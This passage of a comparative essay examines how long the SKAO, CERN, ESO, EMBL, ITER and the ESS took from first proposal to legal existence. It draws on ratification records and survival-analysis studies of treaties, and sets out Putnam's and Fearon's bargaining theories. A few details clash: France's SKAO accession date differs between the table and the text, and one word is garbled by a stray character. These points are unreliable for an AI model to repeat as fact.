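- On 10 August 2000 representatives of eleven countries signed a memorandum that created an international steering committee with 18 members.
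- On 1 January 2005 a new agreement took effect, which enlarged the committee to 21 and provided for a project office. It ran until the end of 2007.

The memorandum of 2000 could arguably count as the first intergovernmental commitment, which would halve the time to that milestone. But the committee could not commit any government to pay for construction. Its job, according to an announcement in SpaceNews, was to promote the telescope and oversee its planning.

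Ekers points to the lack of a suitable institution. Radio astronomy had no equivalent of ESO or CERN, and the scientific unions helped people communicate but "don't build telescopes". He also thinks the project suffered from involving so many people, because nobody could control its scope and every decision depended on consensus. The countries that built their own large test telescopes then developed interests that did not always match those of the joint project.

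Some of the delay would have happened under any form of governance. A square kilometre of conventional dishes would have cost far too much, so the astronomers had to wait for, and help develop, cheaper amplifiers and faster digital processing. In 2005, fifteen years after Socorro, they were still choosing among six shortlisted technologies. ESO's founders had copied existing telescopes to avoid this kind of development work.

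### A British company with three tasks

In November 2011 the partners founded the SKA Organisation, a private non-profit company in Britain. It had to finish choosing a site for the telescope, deliver the design and set up a lasting form of governance. At that time the project office had 11 staff, who moved from temporary rooms at the University of Manchester to a site beside the Jodrell Bank observatory.

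The Square Kilometre Array's partners first had to settle the site. In 2006 the steering committee had narrowed the candidates to southern Africa and a joint bid from Australia and New Zealand. In 2012 the partners chose both. South Africa would get the dishes, which receive higher frequencies, and Australia would get the small antennas, which receive lower ones. The current design has 197 dishes, including 64 that South Africa had already built for its own telescope, and 131,072 antennas, each about two metres tall.

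Dividing the telescope avoided the kind of contest that delayed ITER by eighteen months. This was easier than dividing a fusion reactor, which has to stand in one place, because the telescope's two frequency ranges needed different equipment anyway. But with Britain, which won the headquarters in 2015, the project now had three host countries, and the treaty would let each of them delay all the others.

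International teams of engineers began detailed design in 2013. That October, the partners first considered turning the company into an organization under a treaty. According to SKAO's history, this was because equipment, money and people would have to move easily between three host countries and more than a dozen members. Formal talks began two years later, in the autumn of 2015, under Italian leadership.

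The negotiators agreed on the text in May 2018, after two and a half years. Seven states signed it in Rome ten months later, on 12 March 2019: Australia, China, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Accounts that give three and a half years of negotiation, such as *Founding Members sign SKA Observatory treaty* (Cavallaro, 2019), include the time up to the signing. India and Sweden had helped to negotiate the treaty but still had domestic procedures to complete. New Zealand, which the treaty also lists as a possible signatory, has never signed.

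### Three hosts and two others

Under Article 19 of the *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2023), the convention would enter into force thirty days after Australia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and any two other signatories had deposited their instruments. Unlike the equivalent clauses for CERN, ESO and EMBL, Article 19 did not require these states to cover a minimum share of the budget between them. The convention leaves the amount of each contribution to funding schedules that the council approves later.

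The list kept by the UK government as depositary shows how the signatories met the conditions.

| State | Instrument deposited | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 31 July 2019 | All three hosts and one other state |
| South Africa | 29 May 2020 | Australia, the UK and one other state |
| Australia | 28 September 2020 | The UK and one other state |
| Italy | 30 November 2020 | The UK |
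| United Kingdom | 16 December 2020 | None |

The convention took effect on 15 January 2021. Britain was the last host to ratify but also the fifth state overall, so the requirement that the five include every host caused no delay. It would have done so if Britain had still not ratified when Portugal deposited its instrument on 26 January 2021, because Portugal could not have taken Britain's place.

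Portugal's ratification date often causes confusion. On the day Britain ratified, *SKA Observatory in final sprint before official launch* (Cavallaro, 2020) and *UK ratifies SKA Observatory Convention*, from Britain's research funding agency, UKRI, both listed Portugal among the countries that had already done so. Both probably referred to approval in Lisbon, not to the deposit. The SKAO began with five members.

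Ratification took twenty-two months, twice as long as ITER's, although the SKAO needed only five parties to ratify and ITER needed all of its parties. Four of the five deposited their ratifications during the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have slowed some parliaments but does not explain why only the Netherlands had finished in the year before the pandemic began.

### The members who came later

Nine more states have joined since the treaty took effect.

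| State | Instrument deposited |
|---|---|
| Portugal | 26 January 2021 |
| China | 27 May 2021 |
| Switzerland | 20 December 2021 |
| Canada | 15 March 2024 |
| India | 4 June 2024 |
| Spain | 29 July 2024 |
| Germany | 2 October 2024 |
| Sweden | 9 July 2025 |
| France | 5 May 2026 |

Several of these countries had expected to join much sooner. When the council first met, in February 2021, the Max Planck Institute for Radio Astronomy's *The Square Kilometre Array Observatory (SKAO) is Born* reported that further countries should join within weeks or months. A French official said that France aimed to submit its application to the council in the coming months, but it became a member on 4 June 2026, more than five years later. Sweden's representative said in the same article that the money for construction was secure and the formal process had begun, but Sweden deposited its instrument four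 years and five months later. Lack of money can't have been the main cause of Sweden's delay, so some of the delay must have come from the formalities or a lack of urgency.

The negotiators required only five of the nine negotiating states to join before the SKAO could start. If they had required all nine, it would have started more than four years later, in August 2025, when Sweden joined.

### From the first council to the first image

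The council held its first meeting on 3 and 4 February 2021. Company staff had prepared policies on governance, funding and personnel, which the council had to approve before the company could transfer its employees and assets. In June 2021 the council approved construction. Over the following nine months the SKAO awarded 35 major contracts worth nearly €134 million, mostly for software. Work on the two sites formally began on 5 December 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Square Kilometer Array*.

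In March 2025 the Australian telescope produced its first image, using less than 1 percent of its planned antennas. This was a test during construction, so it does not count as first operation. At the launch in 2021, the SKAO expected construction to take eight years, with the first opportunities for scientific use in the mid-2020s. Eight years from the approval would put completion of the telescopes in mid-2029.

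### What the companies could do, and what had to wait

A company already has most of the legal powers that a founding treaty gives an organization. The table shows what the two companies did with these powers before the permanent organizations replaced them.

| | ESS AB (Sweden) | SKA Organisation (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Ran the project and its design work | Started with the project office's 11 staff |
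| Design | Updated it and produced the cost book | Supervised it, with over 1,000 engineers and scientists in 20 countries |
| Money | Cash almost entirely from the two hosts | Design phase only |
| Buildings | Began the facility itself in 2014 | Headquarters opened in 2019 |
| Construction of the instrument | Began before the ERIC existed | Waited for the treaty and the new council |

The permanent bodies bind governments for the long term, which a company could not do. Members of the ESS cannot leave before the end of 2026, and must give three years' notice. The SKAO's members cannot give notice until January 2031. When it announced the ERIC, the ESS said the change would let the partner countries take part in decisions and fund the facility directly, which suggests that they had done little of either under the Swedish company. The ERIC also gave the organization legal standing in every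 member country and exempted its larger purchases from value added tax. The SKAO's convention includes a protocol on privileges and immunities for similar purposes, and requires its council to agree unanimously on the terms with each host.

The SKAO benefited from the company mainly because the design was ready when the treaty was. The telescopes passed their final overall design review in December 2019, and the company's board endorsed the construction plan before handing over, so the new council could approve construction five months after the treaty entered into force. ITER, by comparison, took about three years to start building. Even so, the SKAO partners had expected at the signing in 2019 to award the first construction contracts from late 2020, and they had to wait until the summer of 2021.

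The choice between an ERIC and a treaty made less difference than one would expect from the twelve days and the twenty-two months. The ESS took four years and seven months from its memorandum to its legal creation, and the SKAO took about five years and three months from the start of treaty talks to entry into force. The two intervals are not quite comparable, because the ESS partners were updating a design as well as preparing statutes. But both groups spent most of the time on matters that don't depend on the legal form, especially who would pay.

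Neither company shortened the first twenty years either, because each was founded only once a site had been chosen or nearly chosen. Founding them earlier might have helped the designers, but somebody would have had to fund them. In Lund, the hosts provided the early money. By June 2015 Sweden and Denmark had contributed cash worth 14 percent of the construction budget, while most of their partners had only declared an intention to join. CERN's governments had together risked less than 3 percent of their construction budget before ratification. Starting with a company requires a host willing to lose a lot of money if the other countries change their minds.

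## The six records compared

Of the six organizations, CERN, ESO and EMBL each took less than eleven years to go from first proposal to legal existence, while ITER, the ESS and the SKAO took between twenty-two and thirty. The median is about sixteen years, but none of the six was close to it. Ratification explains little of the difference, because the five founding treaties all entered into force eleven to twenty-two months after signature.

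| Milestone | CERN | ESO | EMBL | ITER | ESS | SKAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | December 1949 | June 1953 | September 1963 | November 1985 | 1991 | October 1990 |
| First intergovernmental commitment | February 1952 | October 1962 | June 1972 | 1986 | February 2011 | November 2011 |
| Signature | July 1953 | October 1962 | May 1973 | November 2006 | None | March 2019 |
| Entry into force, or other legal creation | September 1954 | January 1964 | July 1974 | October 2007 | August 2015 | January 2021 |
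| First operation | 1957 | End of 1966 | 1974 | 2034 (planned) | Late 2027 or early 2028 (planned) | Mid-2020s (forecast in 2021) |

### Most of the difference comes before signature

| | First proposal to first commitment (years) | First commitment to legal existence (years) | First proposal to signature (years) | Signature to entry into force (months) | First proposal to legal existence (years) |
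|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 15 | 4.8 |
| ESO | 9.3 | 1.3 | 9.3 | 15 | 10.6 |
| EMBL | 8.8 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 14 | 10.8 |
| ITER | About 1 | About 21 | 21.0 | 11 | 21.9 |
| ESS | About 20 | 4.6 | No treaty | No treaty | About 24 |
| SKAO | 21.1 | 9.2 | 28.4 | 22 | 30.3 |
| **Median** | 9.0 | 3.6 | 9.6 | 15 | 16.4 |
| **Range** | 1 to 21.1 | 1.3 to 21 | 3.6 to 28.4 | 11 to 22 | 4.8 to 30.3 |

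The time from first proposal to signature varied much more than the time from signature to entry into force. The gap between the fastest and slowest organizations was almost twenty-five years in the first stage and eleven months in the second. The first stage also varied more in proportion to its length. The SKAO took eight times as long as CERN to reach signature, while the slowest ratification took twice as long as the fastest.

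If every government had ratified on the day it signed, CERN would have taken a quarter less time to found, ESO and EMBL about a ninth less, and ITER and the SKAO about a twentieth less.

The first commitment by governments is a less useful milestone than it looks. In five cases the organization existed within ten years of it. ITER's governments committed themselves within about a year of the first proposal, but only to a design, and the organization took another twenty-one years to come into existence. ESO's figure of 1.3 years is too low because it treats the signature itself as the first commitment. The Belgian bill *Projet de loi portant approbation des Actes internationaux suivants* (Chamber of Representatives, 1967) mentions a conference of governments in Paris on 14 and 15 December 1960. If that conference counts as the first commitment, ESO took three years from then to exist legally.

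Among the six organizations, the time from legal creation to first operation ranges from a few months at EMBL to a planned twenty-seven years at ITER. A median would mean little, since half of the figures are predictions and the predicted dates for ITER and the ESS have slipped several times.

### How much the starting date matters

First proposals are harder to date than treaties. Kowarski traces CERN to private talks among scientists whom the United Nations had called in as experts on the control of atomic energy, but he doesn't give the day they began. For ESO, the Belgian bill starts from the Leiden meeting of June 1953, but under a stricter definition the starting point could be the statement that astronomers signed seven months later, which ESO calls *The Leiden Declaration*. The next table gives the earliest and latest defensible starting dates. Most of the earliest ones rest on private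 talks, so they stretch the definition of a first proposal.

| | Earliest start | Years to legal existence | Latest start | Years to legal existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | July 1946, private talk | 8.2 | June 1950, Rabi's speech in Florence | 4.3 |
| ESO | Spring 1953, Baade's stay in Leiden | About 10.8 | January 1954, the signed statement | 10.0 |
| EMBL | December 1962, conversation at CERN | 11.5 | July 1964, founding of EMBO | 10.0 |
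| ITER | 1982, working group after the Versailles summit | About 25 | 1986, agreement on a joint design | About 21 |
| ESS | 1991, as before | About 24 | May 2002, full proposal in Bonn | 13.3 |
| SKAO | Early 1980s, first ideas | Almost 40 | September 1993, international working group | 27.3 |
| **Median** | | About 18 | | About 11.6 |

CERN was the fastest and the SKAO the slowest on either count. CERN, ESO and EMBL took no more than eleven and a half years even when measured from their earliest start dates, while ITER, the ESS and the SKAO took at least thirteen even when measured from their latest.

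The median depends much more on the choice of start dates. It falls from about sixteen years to under twelve with the latest start dates, and most of that fall comes from the ESS. If the ESS keeps its 1991 start and the others take their latest, the median is 15.5 years. A single disputed date can therefore move the median by about four years. Separate figures of about ten years for the early organizations and more than twenty for the later ones describe the record better than any one average.

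### The last state to ratify

A threshold clause can let one government determine the starting date. France's deposit completed the conditions for ESO and EMBL, Britain completed them for the SKAO, and France and West Germany together completed them for CERN. China completed them for ITER on 24 September 2007, according to NWO-I's *China ratifies ITER agreement* (2007). ITER reported at the time that the other six parties had finished before China's legislature voted.

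The last state to ratify determines when the wait ends, but it adds only the time between the previous state's ratification and its own.

| | Last to deposit | Conditions complete | Conditions complete if that state had gone first | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | France and West Germany | 29 September 1954 | 7 July 1954 | 12 weeks |
| ESO | France | 17 January 1964 | 5 December 1963 | 6 weeks |
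| EMBL | France | 4 July 1974 | 15 February 1974 | 20 weeks |
| SKAO | United Kingdom | 16 December 2020 | 30 November 2020 | 2 weeks |

ESO's figure could be nearly ten weeks, because the lists of ratification dates disagree. The Dutch government's treaty database dates West Germany's ratification to 10 November 1963 rather than 5 December, and Belgium's to 18 July 1967 rather than 2 October. The database's entry for CERN, *Convention for the establishment of a European Organisation for Nuclear Research*, matches Kowarski's dates for all twelve states. The lists agree on the day France joined ESO, so the date of entry into force is not in doubt.

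The clauses partly explain why France appears repeatedly. When the ratifying states must cover 70 or 75 percent of the budget, the state still missing is more likely to be a large contributor, and France paid between 23 and 33 percent in all three cases. But Britain paid the same share as France at CERN and ratified nine months earlier, and EMBL could have started without France if Italy had ratified. The dates don't show whether France was waiting to see what others did or had slow procedures.

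Clauses that let the organizations start before every signatory had ratified saved more time than was lost waiting for the last required states. If all the signatories had needed to ratify, CERN would have started five months later, in February 1955, and ESO three and a half years later, in the summer or autumn of 1967. The SKAO would have waited five more months for China. The intervals after signature are therefore similar partly because the negotiators chose conditions that a few slow governments could not block.

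Belgium's delay at ESO also shows that ratification can be slow even when parliament is not. The bill to approve the convention is dated 24 March 1967, almost four and a half years after Belgium signed. Parliament and the formalities then took about four or six months, depending on which deposit date is right.

### Three European space treaties as a check

The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which built scientific satellites, is a test of whether eleven to twenty-two months is typical. Governments signed its convention on 14 June 1962, and it took effect twenty-one months later, on 20 March 1964, which is near the top of that range.

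Its threshold clause was stricter than CERN's. It asked for six states with 75 percent of contributions, and those states had to include France and every country that would host one of the organization's establishments. The only way round the last condition was a special arrangement to keep the establishment in question running. The copy of the convention that ministers presented to the UK Parliament prints the contribution shares and dates of ratification, from which the sequence is clear:

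1. West Germany became the sixth state to ratify on 24 February 1964. The six covered 74.54 percent of contributions, less than half a percentage point short.
2. Sweden ratified on 7 March and took the total to 79.46 percent. Only the condition about host countries remained, because Italy was due to host an establishment and had not ratified.
3. On 8 March the Italian foreign minister, Giuseppe Saragat, wrote to offer a special arrangement. Italy would provide a site and guarantee the establishment's operation until it could ratify.
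4. All nine governments that received the letter had accepted by 20 March, and the convention took effect that day.

Saragat hoped that Italy would ratify before the end of 1964, but it did so on 18 March 1965, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record. Without the exception, ESRO would have started almost exactly a year later, thirty-three months after signature. The negotiators had included the exception in the clause because they foresaw that a host country might be slow to ratify.

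The European Launcher Development Organisation, which was to build rockets, took slightly longer, at twenty-three months. Its convention is dated 29 March 1962 in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organisation* (1964). A minister told the House of Commons that it had come into force on 29 February 1964, when West Germany deposited its instrument (Hansard, 1964).

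The European Space Agency (ESA), which replaced both organizations, is far outside the range. Ten states signed its convention on 30 May 1975, and all ten had to ratify it. France was again the last to do so, on 30 October 1980, five years and five months after the signing. According to ESA's list, only Sweden, in April, and Switzerland, in November, had deposited their ratifications by the end of 1976.

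The need for unanimity cannot fully explain the delay in ESA's convention, because ITER's treaty also needed every party's ratification and took eleven months. A more likely reason is that ESA already existed in practice. ESA's *Signature of the Convention to entry in force* (2025) explains that ESRO took the new name the day after the signing and kept operating under its old convention, applying the new one wherever the two did not conflict. A resolution allowed it to return to its old name if the new convention was not in force within three years, but it kept the new name after that deadline passed. The arrangement was awkward because the council had to use the old rules whenever its members could not agree unanimously, but satellite work could continue before France ratified.

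Adding these three treaties to the five raises the median time from signature to entry into force from fifteen months to eighteen, and the longest from twenty-two months to sixty-five. The usual wait is still a year or two. ESA's history suggests that a good interim arrangement can remove the pressure to ratify, although ITER's provisional application didn't have that effect.

### The proposals that are missing

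Proposals that failed or are still pending have no founding date. Leaving them out makes founding look faster and more certain than it is.

Leaving out organizations that have not yet been founded can make the median too low. At the end of 2010, only CERN, ESO, EMBL and ITER existed in law, and their median was 10.7 years. A list of founded organizations would have omitted the ESS and the Square Kilometre Array, which had each been pending for about twenty years. Counting each as "at least nineteen years" would have raised the median to about fifteen years or more.

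The International Linear Collider is a proposed accelerator, at least 20 kilometres long, that would collide electrons with positrons. Physicists had worked on several rival designs before an international committee chose the technology for a single worldwide machine in August 2004. The physicists published a full technical design in 2013. Japan, long the expected host, has not agreed to build it.

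Counting from August 2004, the collider has waited more than twenty-two years, already longer than ITER took. The comparison should include it, but not as a project that took twenty-two years, because the true figure is unknown and must be larger than the time elapsed so far. Statisticians call such a case censored. Adding the collider as a seventh case raises the median from 16.4 years to ITER's 21.9. A longer wait would not change this median. Counting from a later date, such as the 2013 design, gives the same result under the standard method for censored data, which uses each unfinished case only for as long as it has been under observation.

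Abandoned proposals need different treatment because they will never have a founding date. If half of all proposals end that way, there is no median time to founding. A better measure is the share of proposals that have become organizations after a given number of years. For the six and the collider, that share is one in seven after ten years and three in seven after twenty. The shares for all proposals are probably lower, since these seven projects are well known and not a fair sample. A complete list would be hard to compile because many proposals end quietly when a ministry does not reply.

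### What six cases cannot separate

ITER, the ESS and the SKAO took longer than the other three. They also came later, were bigger and needed more development work. Any of these differences could explain the extra time, but we can't tell which one does from six cases, because the differences nearly always occur together.

The six records can still rule out some simple explanations. The number of governments does not predict the delay. CERN had twelve founding signatories, more than any of the others, and was the quickest, while the SKAO had seven and was the slowest. Worldwide membership doesn't explain the delay either, since the ESS, a European project, took longer than ITER, a worldwide one. Cost doesn't explain the differences within the early group, because ESO was much cheaper than CERN and took more than twice as long.

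Competition over the site is easier to measure, because the dates of the disputes are known. It deadlocked ITER's negotiations for eighteen months, but ITER would have taken more than twenty years even without that delay. The SKAO's partners split their telescope between two sites and still took thirty years. Competition over the site can explain a year or two of delay, and perhaps more where it discourages governments from committing.

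People close to a project can disagree about what delayed it. Blaauw attributes ESO's delay mainly to doubt about money. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' bill instead says that the delicate choice of a site and Britain's hesitation considerably delayed the draft convention. The Belgian government had a reason to prefer that version, because in 1967 it was explaining to parliament why a 1962 treaty had only just arrived there.

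### Has founding become slower since the 1950s?

In these six records, later proposals generally took longer to lead to a legally established organization. In order of first proposal, the lead times to legal existence are 4.8, 10.6, 10.8, 21.9, 30.3 and about 24 years. The later proposal took longer in fourteen of the fifteen pairs. The exception is the SKAO and the ESS, whose proposals were about a year apart. If lead time were unrelated to proposal date, an order with at most one exception would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time (6 of 720 possible orders).

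That calculation assumes a random sample, but the six are the cases people know, and long, troubled projects such as ITER become well known partly because of their delays. Sorting the projects by founding date would exaggerate the slowdown, because governments planned few joint laboratories before 1945, so an organization founded in 1954 could hardly have been proposed thirty years earlier. Sorting by proposal date makes recent founding look faster, because it misses recent proposals that will take decades, so this bias cannot have produced the slowdown.

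ESRO makes the early period look less uniform. Governments set up its preparatory commission by an agreement of 1 December 1960, and ESRO came into existence three years and four months later. Meanwhile ESO, which involved five of the same governments, was nearing the end of its first decade without a treaty. Speed in the 1960s depended on what governments wanted, and a ten-year delay was already possible.

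The extra decades all came before the treaties were signed, and ratification has not slowed. The intervals from signature to entry into force, in order, are 15, 15, 14, 11 and 22 months, and the two space treaties of 1962 took 21 and 23 months. Parliaments and ministries took about as long to approve the SKAO's convention, from 2019 to 2021, as they had taken to approve a rocket organization's almost sixty years earlier.

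## Statistical studies and theories of how long treaties take

Researchers have timed thousands of trade, investment and environmental treaties. With that many cases, they can estimate the separate effects of different factors, which is not possible with only six organizations. Most of these studies measure time from the start of talks or from when governments sign.

### How the studies measure delay

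The usual method is survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. Applied to treaties, it estimates the hazard rate, which is the chance that a state that has not yet ratified will do so in a given month.

Suppose that 100 states have signed a treaty and each has a 5 percent chance of ratifying in any month. After one month, about 95 still have not ratified. That number falls to 54 after a year and 29 after two. If a constitutional rule halves the monthly chance to 2.5 percent, 74 remain after a year and 54 after two, so it takes twice as long to reach the same number.

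The method takes account of both whether and when a state ratified. It can also use censored cases, which here are states that have still not ratified when the data end. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on environmental treaties, describes both as advantages.

In reality the monthly chance rises and falls. The most common version, the Cox model, doesn't require researchers to specify how:

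h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the chance in month t for a baseline case, each x is a feature such as the number of parties, and each β measures how strongly that feature raises or lowers the chance. If β is −0.69, a one-unit increase in x halves the chance in any given month, because exp(−0.69) is about 0.5.

### More parties, longer talks

In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose applied this model to 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the dates when governments announced that talks would begin and that a deal had been reached. The average gap was 28 months.

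The estimates imply that doubling the number of parties lowers the monthly chance of a deal by about 36 percent. The chance also halves if the parties come from more than one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade reached deals sooner, but the amount the partners already exported to one another made no measurable difference.

Moser and Rose also list the worldwide trade rounds, which they say grew consistently longer as the number of participants rose. The first round took six months with 23 participants, and the Uruguay Round took 91 months with 123. But the third round took seven months with 38 participants, while the next two took 16 and 22 months with only 26 each. Later rounds also covered harder subjects, so the number of participants doesn't fully explain their length. The 88 regional agreements are better evidence, but they exclude failed and unfinished talks, which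 probably makes the average too short.

For a laboratory, the comparable interval is the formal negotiation of its treaty. The next table uses the two estimates to compare each negotiation's monthly chance of success with that of talks between two countries in the same region, assuming equal wealth and openness.

| Negotiation | Governments | Relative chance of finishing in a given month | Actual length |
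|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 12, one region | 32% | 14 months |
| ITER | 7 by the end, several regions | 23% | 53 months |
| SKAO | 9, several regions | 19% | About 30 months |

The estimates correctly rank CERN as the fastest of the three despite its twelve governments, because those governments all came from one region. But they wrongly predict that ITER would finish slightly sooner than the SKAO. ITER took almost twice as long, and its partners spent a third of that time deadlocked over where to build it, aிissue the SKAO's partners could settle by dividing their site.

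The 1992 climate convention is a more extreme exception. Governments negotiated it in fifteen months, from February 1991 to May 1992, according to the Asian Development Bank's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC)*, and more than 150 countries signed it. It imposed few or no specific obligations. A large group can evidently agree quickly on a treaty that requires little of its members, but an agreement to found a laboratory has to commit them to contributing money.

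How long talks take may also depend on who first proposes the agreement. In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) studied 168 agreements and found that talks on subjects other than security were shorter when an intergovernmental organization had proposed the agreement. UNESCO's early role at CERN loosely fits this finding, but the ESS does not, since its first study followed an initiative from the European Commission.

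### What slows ratification

*Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011), the largest of these studies of ratification, covers 2,595 investment treaties signed between pairs of countries from 1959 to 2007. These treaties protect companies that invest abroad. About half were in force within two years of signature. Nearly 80 percent were in force by the end of 2007, but a treaty that France and Chad had signed in 1960 was still not.

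Haftel and Thompson scored each country's legal requirements for ratification from zero, where the government can ratify alone, to three, where it needs more than a simple majority in parliament. They gave each treaty the score of the partner with the stricter rules, assuming that this partner determines when the treaty enters into force. In their model, almost all treaties with a score of zero enter into force within five years, compared with only about half of those that need a majority in both houses of a parliament. Broader political constraints, such as courts, coalition partners and regional governments, also slowed ratification, but by less.

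Countries that had brought a larger share of their earlier investment treaties into force ratified the next one faster. This share covers treaties with all of a country's partners, so it is only indirect evidence that earlier agreements between the same parties save time. Military allies also ratified somewhat faster, while countries with a shared colonial history were slower. ITER's main partners had worked together for twenty years, and their ratification was the fastest of the five founding treaties, but the early American review and Euratom's single ratification explain the speed at least as well.

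Fredriksson and Gaston (2000), in *Ratification of the 1992 Climate Change Convention*, found that countries with higher total carbon dioxide emissions or more civil liberties were more likely to ratify at any given time. They attribute the first result to political pressure on large polluters. The two-thirds vote required in the US Senate need not cause much delay when a treaty imposes few obligations. The United States was the fourth country to ratify the convention. The Senate consented within a month of receiving it, and President George H. W. Bush signed the instrument of ratification four months after signing the convention, according to his statement at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1992).

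*The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) compared the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify if the treaty had precise obligations, monitoring and procedures for settling disputes, or if their constitutions required a supermajority. *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* (Bellelli, Scarpa and Aftab, 2023) found that regional agreements were two and a half times more likely to be ratified than global ones.

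The effect of legal traditions is harder to interpret. Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid (2024), in *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement*, studied 175 countries. At any given time, those with English-style common law were 71 percent more likely to ratify the 2015 climate agreement than those with civil law, the tradition of continental Europe. They argue that common law countries prefer flexible commitments, such as the agreement's non-binding emissions pledges. But this preference can't explain why Haftel and Thompson found that common law countries also ratified investment treaties faster, since those treaties are binding and let companies take governments to arbitration. Britain's record with laboratories is also inconclusive, since it was the first to ratify CERN's convention but the last of the five states that brought the SKAO into existence.

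The laboratories' founding treaties took effect quickly by comparison. All five entered into force less than two years after signature, although each needed at least four ratifications and an investment treaty needs only two.

### Putnam's two tables

One reason may be that governments had already dealt with objections at home before they signed. In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a game played at two tables, with diplomats bargaining with foreign governments at one and with the people whose approval they need at home at the other. He used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that a country's domestic ratifiers would accept. Two governments can make a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

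Suppose two countries want to share the cost of a telescope. The first country's parliament will pay at most 60 percent and the second's at most 55 percent, so any deal in which the first country pays 45 to 60 percent can pass. Then an election leaves the second government dependent on a party that will accept no more than 45 percent, so the first country has to pay at least 55 percent. The second government is now weaker at home but will probably get a better deal. If the party's limit were 35 percent, no deal could pass.

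Haftel and Thompson found that countries with more open and predictable political systems generally ratified treaties faster. They reason that leaders avoid signing treaties they expect to fail at home, so ratification runs into trouble mainly when leaders misjudge the obstacles. France's part in the ESO negotiations is consistent with this explanation, because its ministers changed so often that nobody could be sure what the country would accept.

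When governments review a treaty carefully before signing it, some of the delay comes before signature, where studies of ratification cannot measure it. The early American review of ITER's treaty is an example. Governments are more likely to take this care when founding a laboratory, because finance ministries usually want to know their country's share of the cost before anyone signs.

### Fearon's reason for holding out

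Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, asks why states that would all gain from an agreement still take so long to reach one. Political scientists had generally argued that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with one another for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon accepts this but adds that a long-lasting agreement also fixes its terms for a long time, which gives each side more reason to hold out for better ones.

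He models the bargaining as a war of attrition. Two states must choose between two agreements. Both prefer either one to none, but each favours a different one. Waiting harms them both, and the first to give in accepts the agreement the other favours.

Suppose, for example, that two states disagree over where to build a laboratory. Each would gain €120 million a year as host or €90 million a year as an ordinary member, but neither gains anything until they agree. Both discount future money by 10 percent a year, so the extra €30 million a year from hosting, continued indefinitely, is worth €300 million today. A state loses €7.5 million for each month it waits instead of giving in, a twelfth of the €90 million it would gain each year as an ordinary member.

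Waiting another month costs a state €7.5 million, and it gains €300 million if the other state gives in, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is at least 2.5 percent. If the chance were higher, neither state would give in, and if it were lower, neither would wait. The standoff can therefore continue only if each state has a 2.5 percent chance of giving in each month. The chance that one of them gives in is then about 5 percent a month, which makes the average wait 20 months.

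| Assumption | Extra value of being host | Cost of waiting a year, for each state | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | €300 million | €90 million | 20 months |
| Discount rate of 5 percent instead of 10 | €600 million | €90 million | 40 months |
| Laboratory loses all its value five years from now | €118 million at first | €90 million | Under 8 months |
| Host pays the other state €10 million a year | €100 million | €100 million | 6 months |

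Fearon's general formula for the average wait is

T = (x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

The two states divide a yearly benefit of 1, of which the first gets x under the agreement it prefers and y under the other. The discount rate is r, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement. As r approaches zero, the wait grows without limit, because more patient states value the better terms more and lose less by postponing the benefits.

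The formula applies only if there is a standoff, since one state may give in at once. Fearon says his most restrictive assumption is probably that states choose between only two agreements. If states can propose any division and know each other's interests, the standard models predict immediate agreement. If they don't know how much the other side has to lose, delay is possible again, because a state can hold out to show that it is able to wait. In other models, the harm from waiting has the opposite effect. In one that Fredriksson and colleagues describe, countries accept a worse climate agreement now because a better one would take too long.

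*Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) tested Fearon's theory directly on a random sample of agreements on various subjects and found support for it. Agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or an otherwise short expected life. Governments may put end dates mainly on agreements that were already easier to reach, so the end date may not have caused the whole difference.

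CERN shows the same contrast. Governments took about two months to agree on an interim arrangement meant to last eighteen months, then fourteen months to agree on a convention that no member could leave for seven years. But the interim agreement also involved far less money, which may be partly why it was quicker to negotiate.

Fearon's theory explains the ITER site dispute well. Only one site could be chosen, and the host would keep it for decades. The dispute ended after Europe offered Japan enough to narrow the difference between winning and losing the site, as in the last row of the table.

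The losses from waiting explain more of the six histories than the length of the commitment does. All the founding treaties were meant to last, but governments differed in how much they lost without an agreement. No European country could afford a laboratory like CERN alone, so each year without it was a loss. EMBL's biologists, the ESS's future users and Britain's astronomers all had alternatives, so they lost less by waiting.

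The theory explains much less about the early years. France had hardly begun to bargain when it failed to commit to ESO in 1957, so it wasn't holding out for better terms. Bargaining had hardly begun on the Square Kilometre Array in the 1990s either, when astronomers were still working out how to build it.

### What a higher threshold gains and costs

Governments may also delay because they hope to benefit from a treaty without joining it. Economists have studied this mainly for environmental agreements. In some of the models that Bellelli and colleagues survey, requiring a minimum number of participants can help.

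Suppose ten states could each spend €15 million a year on cleaner air, and each state's spending is worth €3 million a year to every one of the ten, including itself. If all ten spend the money, each gets €30 million in benefits for its €15 million. But a state's own €15 million brings it only €3 million, so each does better by not spending, whatever the others do.

A threshold clause changes a state's incentive to join. If the treaty takes effect only with six members, a state that would be the sixth can pay €15 million to join and receive €18 million in benefits, or refuse and receive nothing. Six states therefore have a reason to join, while the other four get clean air without paying. If the threshold is ten, no state can benefit without paying, and each member's net gain is €15 million, compared with €3 million when only six join.

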